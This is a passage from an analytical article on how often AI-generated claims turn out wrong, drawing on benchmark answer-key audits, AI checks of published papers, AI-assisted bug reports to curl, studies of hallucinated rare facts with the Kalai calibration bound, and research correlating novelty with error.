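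These scores allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 contradicted the original key on 67% of all text-only questions. The repairs raised its overall score by 10 percentage points, so if it gave the same answers to both versions of the exam, at least 15% of its contradictions were right (10 out of 67). The true share could be as high as 21%, because some answers may have matched the original version of a question but not the repaired one. The same calculation gives shares between 11% and 21% for the other six models.

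The estimate has several weaknesses. Some repairs rewrote the question, and a model may have failed the original only because the question lacked necessary information. Models also proposed some of the repairs, which may have moved the new answers closer to what models usually say, although experts made the final decisions. But some of the 689 unsettled questions probably have wrong keys too, and right answers to those still count as errors. All seven models date from early 2026 or before.

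It is also debatable whether some of the original answers were wrong. One question was about a way of speeding up language models in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The task was to state how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The answer in the original key was less than 100% of the time, because the hardware rounds the two calculations slightly differently. In the repaired key it is 100%, as the theory predicts. The question's writer could reasonably reply that the first answer describes real machines.

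A model's confidence gives only a weak hint that a question is faulty. When Zhai and colleagues repaired badly worded questions, the models' stated confidence rose by an average of 2 to 11 points out of 100, depending on the model. The standard grading procedure can't detect a wrong answer key. The exam's organisers told the second model they used as a grader not to argue for any answer but the official one, so an answer that correctly contradicts the key counts as an error until someone audits the key.

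### Flaw rates for selected problems

OpenAI found an even higher flaw rate in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks models to fix problems in real software and runs tests on their solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

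The 59.4% is the share of problems with flawed tests. The share of rejected solutions that are right could be lower, because a model can submit a wrong solution to a problem with flawed tests. Suppose each of the 138 problems has one rejected solution. If half of the solutions to the roughly 82 problems with flawed tests were right, as with the faulty exam questions, and all the others were wrong, then about 41 of the 138 rejected solutions, or 30%, would be right.

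The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark either, because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, and models can fail because a test rejects correct solutions. If the other 362 problems had no flaws, the rate for the full set would be 16%. Some of them probably have flaws, so the true rate is likely to be higher than 16% but well below 59.4%.

In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematical problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The correction covered the full set, so the rate is not inflated by a focus on problems that models failed. But it doesn't show how many official answers were wrong, or how often a model was marked wrong for a right answer.

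Professional exams can also have faulty questions. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, asked six medical experts to grade models' free-text answers to questions from exams for Polish doctors. The experts discarded 167 of 1,200 samples (14%) because the question was invalid (out of date, for example). The team had removed the multiple-choice options, which may have made some questions unclear, so 14% is not the error rate of the official answer keys.

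A senior physician then examined 74 cases in which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven AI judges. In three of these (4%), the official answer conflicted with current medical knowledge. That rate is low, but the models weren't disputing the official answer in these cases. They were given it and usually rejected answers that didn't match it, even those that fitted another valid reading of the question. The human experts usually accepted such answers.

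### Errors in published papers

A model checking a paper has been asked to look for mistakes, unlike a model that happens to disagree with the answer key while taking an exam. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated tables and contradictions between the text and the results. Another copy removed flags it judged to be false and marked which of the rest could change a result or mislead readers. The researchers told both copies to ignore matters of opinion, such as whether a method was novel.

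The researchers then checked every flag in 60 of the papers themselves:

| Result | Flags | Share of all flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the checker | 316 | 100% |
| Confirmed as mistakes | 263 | 83% |
| Confirmed, and serious according to the researchers | 86 | 27% |
| Confirmed, and serious according to both the researchers and the checker | 62 | 20% |

The claim error rate was 17%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 21%. One confirmed mistake was in a 2018 paper that gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the right figure must have come from its training.

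A claim that a paper has a serious mistake is less reliable than the 83% suggests. The checker marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as serious, and the researchers agreed about 62 of those. It may also have marked some of the 53 false flags as serious. So between 48% (if it marked all 53) and 82% (if it marked none) of its serious flags identified mistakes that were both real and serious.

All 60 papers had at least one flag for a serious mistake, so they are not typical of the 2,500. The researchers also had an interest in the checker's success, so a neutral panel might have confirmed fewer flags. The 83% covers only mistakes with a clear right answer, which leaves out many reasons a paper's conclusion can be wrong, such as a poorly designed experiment.

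The checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers, so being flagged is little evidence that a paper is worse than others. Bianchi and colleagues also report that the average number of flags per paper at NeurIPS rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The rise is good evidence of more mistakes only if the share of false flags stayed about the same, and the overall figure of 83% doesn't show whether it did.

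Other studies mostly measure recall, the share of existing mistakes that a model finds, by inserting errors into papers and counting how many the model catches. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) reports an experiment by Liu and Shah in which models caught 7 of 13 errors planted in computer science papers. Bianchi and colleagues' checker caught 60% of 90 errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in ten papers and cites a University of Chicago group whose best system caught 71.6%.

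A model can have good recall even if most of its objections are wrong, since a model that objected to every sentence would catch every planted error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* acknowledges that models also report illogical or invented errors, and that experts would have to check each objection to measure how often this happens. It also warns that planted errors may differ from natural ones. Models might spot the obvious mistakes that researchers tend to plant but miss the ones that matter most.

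### Reports of software flaws

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have had to judge many unsolicited AI-assisted claims. In April 2019, the project began paying people who reported security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that these rewards had led to about 87 confirmed flaws and cost over $100,000. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, after AI-generated reports had pushed the share of valid reports below one in 20, according to the summary of a talk by Stenberg, in *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. Some of the bad reports described functions that did not exist.

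The confirmed share then recovered within months. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), daily.dev's summary of a post by Stenberg, reports that the project went back to the reporting platform HackerOne in March and that the share returned to about 15–16%. Nearly every report now shows signs of AI assistance. Willison's *The pressure* (2026) quotes Stenberg as writing in May that more than one report was arriving a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that their quality was "way higher than ever before".

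Better models could explain the recovery, but so could the end of the payments, which removed a reason to send in doubtful reports. Both changes happened at about the same time, so the figures can't separate their effects. The figure of one in 20 covers reports of every kind, so it is also unclear how AI-assisted reports compared with others before 2026. Some AI-assisted reports were good even then. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* cites a Swedish news site's report that Stenberg knew of more than 100 that had led to corrections, though the exact share was impossible to determine.

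Some of the 84–85% of recent reports that curl did not confirm as security flaws may describe real mistakes in the code that no attacker could exploit. The claim of a security flaw would be wrong in those cases, but fixing the mistake might still improve the program.

An AI laboratory's confirmation rate for the flaws it reports can't be compared directly with curl's, because the laboratory's staff can discard bad reports before a maintainer sees them. Suppose only 5% of a model's raw reports are valid, as in curl's worst period. If the staff pass on 90% of the valid reports and 2% of the others, about 70% of the reports that reach maintainers will be valid, even though the model is no better than the ones behind curl's bad reports.

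### Who pays for a wrong challenge

The confirmed share also determines how many claims someone has to check to find a valid one. If 5% are valid, they have to check 20 on average.

| Claims | Share right | Checks per valid claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5's flags in AI papers | 83% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5's flags for serious mistakes | 48–82% | 1.2–2.1 |
| Contradictions of the original key to Humanity's Last Exam | 11–21% | 5–9 |
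| Security reports to curl, before payments ended | Below 5% | More than 20 |
| Security reports to curl, after March 2026 | 15–16% | 6–7 |

GPT-5's flags have the best record in the table partly because a second copy of the model had already filtered them, and partly because they concern small, checkable mistakes. The exam answers that contradicted the key were unfiltered, and came from models that were simply answering questions, often with little chance of being right. An audit would take much less work if it covered only the questions on which several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, although models from different companies can share a mistake.

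Bianchi and colleagues had to check the flags they generated, so a stricter filter would have saved them work. People who send reports to curl don't have that incentive to filter, because the maintainers do the checking. Curl paid over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed flaws, an average of roughly $1,150 each. If a report cost $5 to generate and send, it was worth sending whenever its chance of success was above about 0.4%. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that payment gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam created a milder version of this problem, because a wrong answer key helped a question qualify even if its writer had made an honest mistake.

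In a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, Stenberg wrote that bad reports take "a serious mental toll" and sometimes take a long time to disprove. This is still a problem, even though a larger share of reports has been valid since March. At one report a day, with 15–16% confirmed, the project would have to investigate more than 300 unconfirmed reports a year and fix more than 50 real flaws. Stenberg described working longer hours than ever before.

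Curl has also tried to deter bad reports by threatening to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who wastes the maintainers' time. Like the negative marks in First Proof's third batch, this gives people a reason to check before they submit. Maintainers can also run the model themselves. In May 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. Maintainers who use it still have to check what it finds, but they can decide how many claims to generate and when to stop.

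## Are claims about rare facts more often hallucinated?

Some of the worst errors in AI-written proofs and security reports concern obscure details, such as a theorem that isn't in the paper cited for it, or a function that doesn't exist in curl. Obscure facts are easier to study than new discoveries because graders can look up the answers. Studies of obscure facts may help predict how often new claims are wrong, but only if we distinguish rarity from novelty.

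A fact is rare if few sources state it. For example, a minor politician's birthday may appear in only one obituary. A model may have memorised that birthday during training, but no source states a truly new claim, so the model has to work it out or guess. A rare fact is also different from an unusual answer, since a model can give an unusual answer about a celebrity.

### How accuracy falls with popularity

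*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 short questions, such as who directed a given film. It measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A far smaller model, with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), answered about 15% of those 4,000 correctly. Larger models improved mostly on questions about popular subjects.

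Popularity mattered less when the answer was easy to guess. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and showed no clear trend with popularity, probably because the models could often infer a country from a name.

Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the relevant training documents directly. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% with about 10 such documents to over 55% with 10,000. Accuracy rose about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase, so a few extra documents help much more with a rare fact than with a common one. These counts overstate how often the data gave the answer, because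 only a third of the documents in a sample of 300 contained enough information to answer the question.

Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. When people answered similar questions with the relevant text in front of them, they did best on those with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model without the documents relevant to some of the questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many such documents, which is good evidence that the number of relevant documents affects accuracy.

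One estimate, based on the trend in BLOOM's results, is that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on rare facts. This estimate assumes that only model size changes.

### Is the curve flatter in newer models?

Newer models describe obscure subjects more accurately than older models did, but still less accurately than famous ones. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, asked GPT-5 to describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They split each category into three groups, each with a third of the category's Wikipedia views. Software then broke every description into short statements and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia page. The table shows the share of statements that the page supported.

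| Popularity | Rivers | Disasters | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most viewed | 74% | 88% | 77% |
| Middle | 63% | 85% | 72% |
| Least viewed | 50% | 63% | 63% |

The drop was steeper for a small Llama model, whose score for rivers fell from 58% to 25%.

An unsupported statement may still be true, because an obscure river may have a short page that leaves out many facts. When Braslavski and colleagues gave the checker more Wikipedia pages, the gap between GPT-5's scores for the most and least viewed subjects shrank from 14–25 points to 8–14, but mostly because scores for famous subjects fell, so the extra text may have made the checker less accurate. River lengths are a cleaner test. GPT-5's typical error was 51 km for the most viewed rivers and 99 km for the least viewed, even though the least viewed rivers are generally shorter.

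A model can get a rare fact wrong because it never stored the fact or because it can't recall what it stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated these causes for 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original text up to the fact and had it supply the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, such as where the band Oasis played its first show and which band played its first show at that club. A fact counted as recalled only if the model was usually right on all four.

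These results are for Gemini 3 Pro. "Reasoning" means the model worked through intermediate steps before answering. The last row is the row above plus the published gains from reasoning.

| | Least viewed fifth of pages | Most viewed fifth of pages | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
| Recalled with reasoning, if stored | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

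Reasoning therefore reduced the effect of rarity but didn't remove it. Model size mostly affected how many facts a model had stored. In Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the smallest version to 23% in the largest. All these facts came from Wikipedia, so even the rarest are probably better documented than a birthday that appears only in a single obituary.

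Reasoning made no visible difference in a smaller test of questions such as how many Premier League goals the footballer Jihai Sun scored, reported in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 answered 22% of them wrongly, and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, 25%. Both almost always gave an answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered every question and was wrong on 10%. Judging by the percentages, there were only 39 questions, so the 95% interval for Gemini's error rate runs from 4% to 24%.

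The best-known tests of obscure facts are less useful for this comparison, because a single overall score doesn't show how accuracy changes with rarity. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short questions on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the newer GPT-5. FACTS Parametric, one part of the benchmark described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), tests recall of facts from training. Its questions all have answers in Wikipedia, but the developers kept only those that were hard for models. A low score may therefore reflect this selection as well as the rarity of the facts.

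Letting a model search for the answer can help much more than adding parameters. In the PopQA experiments, a program found a relevant Wikipedia passage and added it to each question. With this help, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat an unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions. On popular subjects, misleading passages sometimes made large models less accurate. Kandpal and colleagues found that even with search, accuracy still depended slightly on the number of relevant documents. These models date from 2022 or earlier, so the results don't show how much of the gap between rare and common facts remains for a current model that can search the web.

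### Separating errors from abstentions

PopQA and the BLOOM tests measured only the share of correct answers, so they don't distinguish invented answers from abstentions. Two models with the same knowledge can hallucinate at very different rates. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each matched the reference description of 38.8% of subjects, but Llama abstained more often, and its hallucination rate was 30%, compared with 59% for Gemma. Jackson and colleagues' main score for AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers more than abstentions.

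A model writing freely about a subject can also abstain by leaving things out. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares models' statements about 600 subjects and measures each subject's popularity by how many facts the database Wikidata lists for it. The table gives the share of each model's statements marked incorrect.

| Model | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 36% | 38% |
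| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63% | 57% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54% | 57% | 57% |

Only DeepSeek V3.2 had the expected pattern. GPT-5.4 included 34% of the known facts about the least popular subjects and 47% of those about the most popular, but its statements about the least popular subjects were more accurate. It may have left out low-confidence details. A model can therefore produce fewer of the known facts about less popular subjects without having a higher error rate in its claims about them.

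The error rate is harder to measure when many claims can't be verified. *LLMpedia* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to write about a million encyclopedia articles, moving step by step from a starting topic to more remote ones. In a sample of articles on subjects that also have a Wikipedia page, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% one step away to 56% six steps away. The share found to be false stayed below 2%, while the share that could not be verified rose from 4% to 43%. Among claims that could be checked, the error rate rose from about 2% to 3.5%. If all the unverifiable claims were false, the error rate at the sixth step would be 44%. The true rate there is probably between 3.5% and 44%, because some of the unverifiable claims may be invented details that no source would mention.

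*PhantomBench* (2026) tested the extreme case of rarity by asking six models about things that don't exist. On average, the models hallucinated in 33% of cases when asked what an invented term or entity meant, but in only 16% when asked whether it existed. Their overall rates ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low hallucination rate may partly reflect a tendency to abstain on any question.

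### Why facts seen once predict errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation builds on a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) about "arbitrary facts", which follow no pattern that a model could learn. For instance, a person's birthday can't be inferred from their name.

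The theorem also requires a calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often statements occur in real text. If the model gives a group of statements a combined probability of 20%, they should make up about 20% of the statements in real text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes a model towards calibration by rewarding accurate predictions of text.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all true, and 20 million of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. The argument then has four steps:

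1. If someone removes a random statement from the data, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the data doesn't give that person's birthday. The next birthday statement that anyone writes is in much the same position, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns someone whose birthday the model has never seen.
2. A calibrated model produces birthday statements in roughly the proportions of real text. About 20% of the ones it produces will therefore be new to it.
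3. The model has no reason to prefer one date to another for these people, so it guesses right about once in 365 tries.
4. About 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of its birthday statements will be wrong.

The first step is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's. It uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be of a kind not yet seen. A naturalist could use it to estimate the chance that the next butterfly will belong to an unrecorded species.

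The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 20 million people appeared once each and the other 80 million statements covered 4 million people 20 times each, 83% of the people in the data would appear only once. The model can still get those people's birthdays right, because it can memorise a birthday that appears once. The predicted errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared. The theorem thus uses the facts that appear once to estimate how often a model will be asked about facts missing from its training data.

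Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to models that answer questions and sometimes say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. In the birthday example, s is 20%, m is 364 and N is 100 million. The bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ, or about 18% minus the miscalibration. They also prove that a calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so no one can raise the bound by much.

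The result follows from a more general link between producing statements and judging whether they are true. A program can sort true statements from false ones by accepting only those to which a language model gives a high enough probability. If no program can tell whether a birthday it hasn't seen is true, a calibrated model can't avoid producing false birthdays.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) supports the theorem with controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. This fits the theorem, because greater miscalibration (a larger δ) lowers the bound on the hallucination rate.

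### Ways around the bound

The bound applies to a calibrated model, and developers don't have to keep a model calibrated. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Later training can move a model in this direction. In OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this stage largely because most tests give no credit for declining to answer.

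Search avoids the problem by giving the model information it did not learn in training. A model that finds the obituary does not need to guess the birthday. If the search fails, the model must again guess or abstain.

The bound also doesn't explain every hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that most references to books and articles appear many times in training data, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The false citations in First Proof's AI-written proofs therefore probably have other causes, such as poor recall or limited storage.

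The proofs also make the simplifying assumptions that training statements are true and drawn independently from an unchanging world, that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, and that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. False statements in real training data would tend to raise the error rate. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that other complications, such as several facts in one document, might lower it.

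### From birthdays to scientific claims

The 20% in the birthday example doesn't carry over to science, because it applies only when people ask about the same mix of facts that appears in the training data. Scientists who want a discovery ask about things that no one has published, so the share of facts they ask about that are unseen is close to 100%, however few facts appeared only once in training.

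The error rate then depends on whether the model can infer the answer from what it does know. If it can't, it has to guess, and it will be wrong more often when there are more plausible answers. Guesses at a birthday are wrong 99.7% of the time, while guesses at yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers are wrong half the time. Many scientific hypotheses are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a drug slows the growth of certain cells. The formula sets no limit for these, because m is 1, which makes 2/m larger than any possible error rate.

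The theorem doesn't cover claims that a model can derive. Kalai and Vempala note that no one may ever have written down 17 < 124,398, but a model that has learned how numbers work can still state it correctly. A new mathematical proof is far harder to produce, but its conclusion also follows from known axioms, so errors come from faulty reasoning or false premises rather than a missing fact. The error rates in First Proof can therefore fall as models improve without contradicting the theorem.

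Experimental hypotheses are usually only partly predictable. A model can infer something about a drug from chemically similar drugs and the protein it blocks, but a particular cell line may respond in a way that no existing data would predict. The argument about birthdays applies only to the unpredictable part, and nobody knows how large that part is. A model that picks successful drugs more often than chance has found some pattern, which is another reason to compare its candidates with randomly chosen ones.

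Better scores on obscure facts are also weak evidence that a model makes better discoveries. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning helped the strongest reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. These were simple facts that a model mostly has to remember, so the 20% figure doesn't measure success at scientific reasoning. But the results show that much of the recent progress on rare facts came from better access to stored information, which doesn't exist for a new claim.

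New claims can still depend on rare facts as premises. If an argument depends on five obscure facts and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it will get all five right only 59% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. *CommonWhy* (2026) tests something similar with questions that ask for the cause of an event or situation and require the same kinds of reasoning for well-known and obscure subjects. Models generally did worse on the obscure ones, but OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, did nearly the same on both, scoring 67.9% on obscure subjects and 68.5% on well-known ones. Even logically correct answers often contained hallucinated facts, especially about obscure subjects.

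## Are the more novel outputs of a model more often wrong?

To find out whether a model's more novel outputs are more often wrong, it is better to compare outputs from one set, all for the same kind of task. Comparing error rates between fields can't show this. Aletheia's answers to open Erdős problems failed far more often than Claude's changes to old Kaggle programs, but the problems were also much harder, and the failures were of a different kind.

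Researchers usually summarise how two scores are related with a correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. Most studies have correlated ratings of novelty with ratings of feasibility or usefulness. Neither is the same as truth, since an idea can be useless without containing a false claim.

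### Ratings compared with other ratings

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six small open-weight models a standard creativity test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a brick or a fork. Each model supplied 20 uses, and people recruited online rated them. Uses rated as more original tended to be rated as less useful (r = −0.49, 95% interval −0.62 to −0.34), and the negative correlation was stronger between surprise and usefulness (r = −0.64, 95% interval −0.73 to −0.52).

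Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, asked 140 people and seven language models for new features for ten products, such as a backpack or a car. Half of the ideas had to borrow a property from something chosen at random, such as a cactus, and the other half had to meet a user need. About ten members of the public rated each of the 2,800 ideas as if judging pitches from start-ups. Ideas rated more original were rated much less feasible (r = −0.74) but hardly less useful (r = −0.08). The same patterns appeared among the models' ideas alone, so they don't just reflect a difference between human and AI ideas.

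Disagreement between raters usually weakens a correlation. Liu and colleagues measured this disagreement by splitting each idea's raters into two groups and comparing the groups' averages, which gave a reliability of 0.81 for originality and 0.80 for feasibility. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of these two numbers, which changes it from −0.74 to −0.92. The corrected figure is probably too strong, because the same people gave both scores, and someone who found an idea bizarre may have marked it as both original and infeasible.

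Expert reviewers in the 2024 comparison of human and AI research ideas rated more novel proposals almost as feasible as the others. Their novelty and feasibility scores had a correlation of only −0.07, which chance could easily produce even if all 298 reviews counted as independent. These scores give little support to the report in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) that more original proposals in that comparison were less feasible. The reviewers also expected the more novel proposals to work slightly better.

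The table adds the scores that Si and colleagues collected after researchers had carried out 43 of those ideas.

| Outputs | Scores compared | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses for everyday objects | Originality and usefulness | −0.49 |
| Uses for everyday objects | Surprise and usefulness | −0.64 |
| Product ideas | Originality and feasibility | −0.74 |
| Product ideas | Originality and usefulness | −0.08 |
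| Research proposals | Novelty and feasibility | −0.07 |
| Research proposals | Novelty and expected effectiveness | 0.36 |
| Finished research projects | Novelty and effectiveness in experiments | 0.29 |
| Finished research projects | Novelty and technical soundness | 0.39 |

Soundness is the closest of these measures to correctness, and the more novel projects scored higher on it. This may be a halo effect, in which reviewers who like a project rate it higher on everything. Projects whose effectiveness scores fell more after execution also tended to lose more on novelty (r = 0.43), which is consistent with a halo effect. Such an effect could hide a real tendency for novel ideas to fail.

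Some researchers have a language model score novelty instead, which is cheaper but introduces other errors. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models on research ideas whose novelty human reviewers had clearly praised or disputed. When they told the models that reviewers had found one idea in each pair novel and the other not, the verdicts changed on more than half of the pairs in some cases. Giving the models related papers or more time to reason helped little. A correlation between novelty and error that is based on such scores could therefore change considerably with the wording of the prompt.

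Yu and colleagues used model judges to compare five systems that generate research ideas. When the systems ran on GPT-5.4, those with more original ideas generally had less feasible ones, and the correlation between the systems' average originality and feasibility scores was −0.94. When they ran on GLM-5.2, the correlation was only −0.25. One of the five systems, a single plain prompt, produced the least original and second least feasible ideas when run on GLM-5.2. Neither correlation is precise, because there were only five systems. Both also compare whole systems, so the correlation among one system's ideas could differ.

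### Does originality have to cost usefulness?

Liu and colleagues also compared the most original tenth of human ideas with the most original tenth of the models' ideas. When people and models both had to borrow from a random source, these two sets of ideas were about equally original, but the human ideas scored 0.81 points lower for usefulness on a five-point scale. For example, one person given a pickle as inspiration proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed, which scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.

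This gap in usefulness appeared only when the source was random. When people and models started from users' needs, the most original human ideas were about as useful as the models' most original ideas, though less original.

Liu and colleagues think the difference comes from what people and models borrow. Given a cactus, people tended to copy its appearance, for example by putting thorns on a backpack to deter thieves. A model copied a function and proposed a backpack whose tiny spines collect drinking water from the air. Human ideas that borrowed a function were more useful and slightly more original than those that borrowed an appearance. One researcher classified all the borrowed ideas by hand, so the distinction depends partly on her judgement.

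Nobody built the backpack, and the raters may have found it useful because it was described as if it worked. If models are better than people at making an unworkable mechanism sound practical, their ideas would appear to avoid the trade-off without being any more likely to succeed.

Schapiro and colleagues tried to make models more original by increasing the weights that mattered more for prompts like "Surprise me" than for prompts like "Be precise". The altered models suggested uses for objects that were more original and surprising, but less useful. One model suggested hollowing out a book and gluing in wooden strips to make a marimba.

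The altered models' accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions also fell, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. When the researchers tried to avoid changing the weights that mattered for such questions, accuracy fell by another 0.7 points. They conclude that the same weights support unusual ideas and factual recall. But enlarging many weights might damage a model whichever ones are chosen, and making equally large changes to random weights could test this. Either way, the result is evidence that making a model more creative can make it less accurate, but it doesn't show that the model's most creative answers are the inaccurate ones.

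### Do early scores predict results?

Ratings of the finished product can't show whether novelty was a warning sign at the start. For that, researchers need to score an idea's novelty before anyone tests it. Si and colleagues have scores for the same ideas before and after execution, and report how strongly each score correlates with its later version:

| Score | 24 AI ideas | 19 human ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
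| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. To be significant, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.40 with 24 ideas, or about ±0.46 with 19. The 95% interval for the correlation between early and late novelty scores of AI ideas runs from −0.42 to 0.39, so the two could be moderately related in either direction. The correlation of −0.32 for excitement suggests that the AI ideas reviewers liked more at first tended to do worse later, but its interval, from −0.64 to 0.09, includes zero.

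To learn whether novel ideas fail more often, we'd need to compare ideas' novelty scores before execution with their effectiveness scores afterwards. The published tables don't include this correlation, because they compare each score only with the same score after execution. Even the missing correlation would be hard to interpret, because the correlations in the table are weak. If one group of experts finds an idea novel and a later group doesn't, it's unclear whether the idea should count as novel.

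Yu and colleagues provide a rough comparison of judged feasibility with results. Model judges rated their system's ideas slightly more original but about a point less feasible, on a ten-point scale, than those of an older system, The AI Scientist-v2. The same software then carried out ideas from both systems, producing valid results on 17 machine-learning tasks. The new system's ideas did better on 11 tasks, worse on five and tied on one. If neither system had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about 21% of the time.

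The judges had rated a different set of ideas on other topics, so this result doesn't show that they were wrong about feasibility. The scores may also change, because the organisers of one set of tasks released corrected versions of six of its tasks in October 2026. On one task, the team could not find the proposed mechanism in the saved code, so the result there may be weak evidence about the idea itself.

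### Unusual answers to the same question

An answer can also be unusual for the model that gives it. Researchers can find such answers by asking the model the same question many times and grouping the replies by meaning. If 14 of 20 replies name one town, four name another and two name a third, the second and third towns are rare answers for that model. The self-consistency method accepts the largest group's answer and discards the rest.

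Semantic entropy measures how widely the replies are spread. It equals −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. It is 0.80 for the three towns, 0 if all 20 replies agree, and about 3 if all 20 differ. A high value suggests that the model is guessing, so even its most common answer may be wrong. In an extreme example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, all of them false.

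If a question has one right answer and a model's most common answer is right, all its other answers are wrong. So if a model's most common answer is usually right, its rare answers will usually be wrong. In an invented example of how large the difference in accuracy can be, a model answers 100 questions 20 times each, and its most common answer is right on 70 of them.

| Questions | Replies with the most common answer | Minority replies | Right minority replies |
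| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 where the most common answer is right | 1,120 | 280 | 0 |
| 30 where it is wrong | 300 | 300 | 60 |

About 79% of the replies that give the most common answer are right (1,120 of 1,420), compared with 10% of the minority replies (60 of 580). With real data, one can calculate the accuracy of the minority replies even if nobody has graded them separately. It equals (a − wA)/(1 − w), where a is the accuracy of all replies, w is the share that give the most common answer, and A is the accuracy of that share. Here it is (0.59 − 0.71 × 0.789)/0.29, or 10%.

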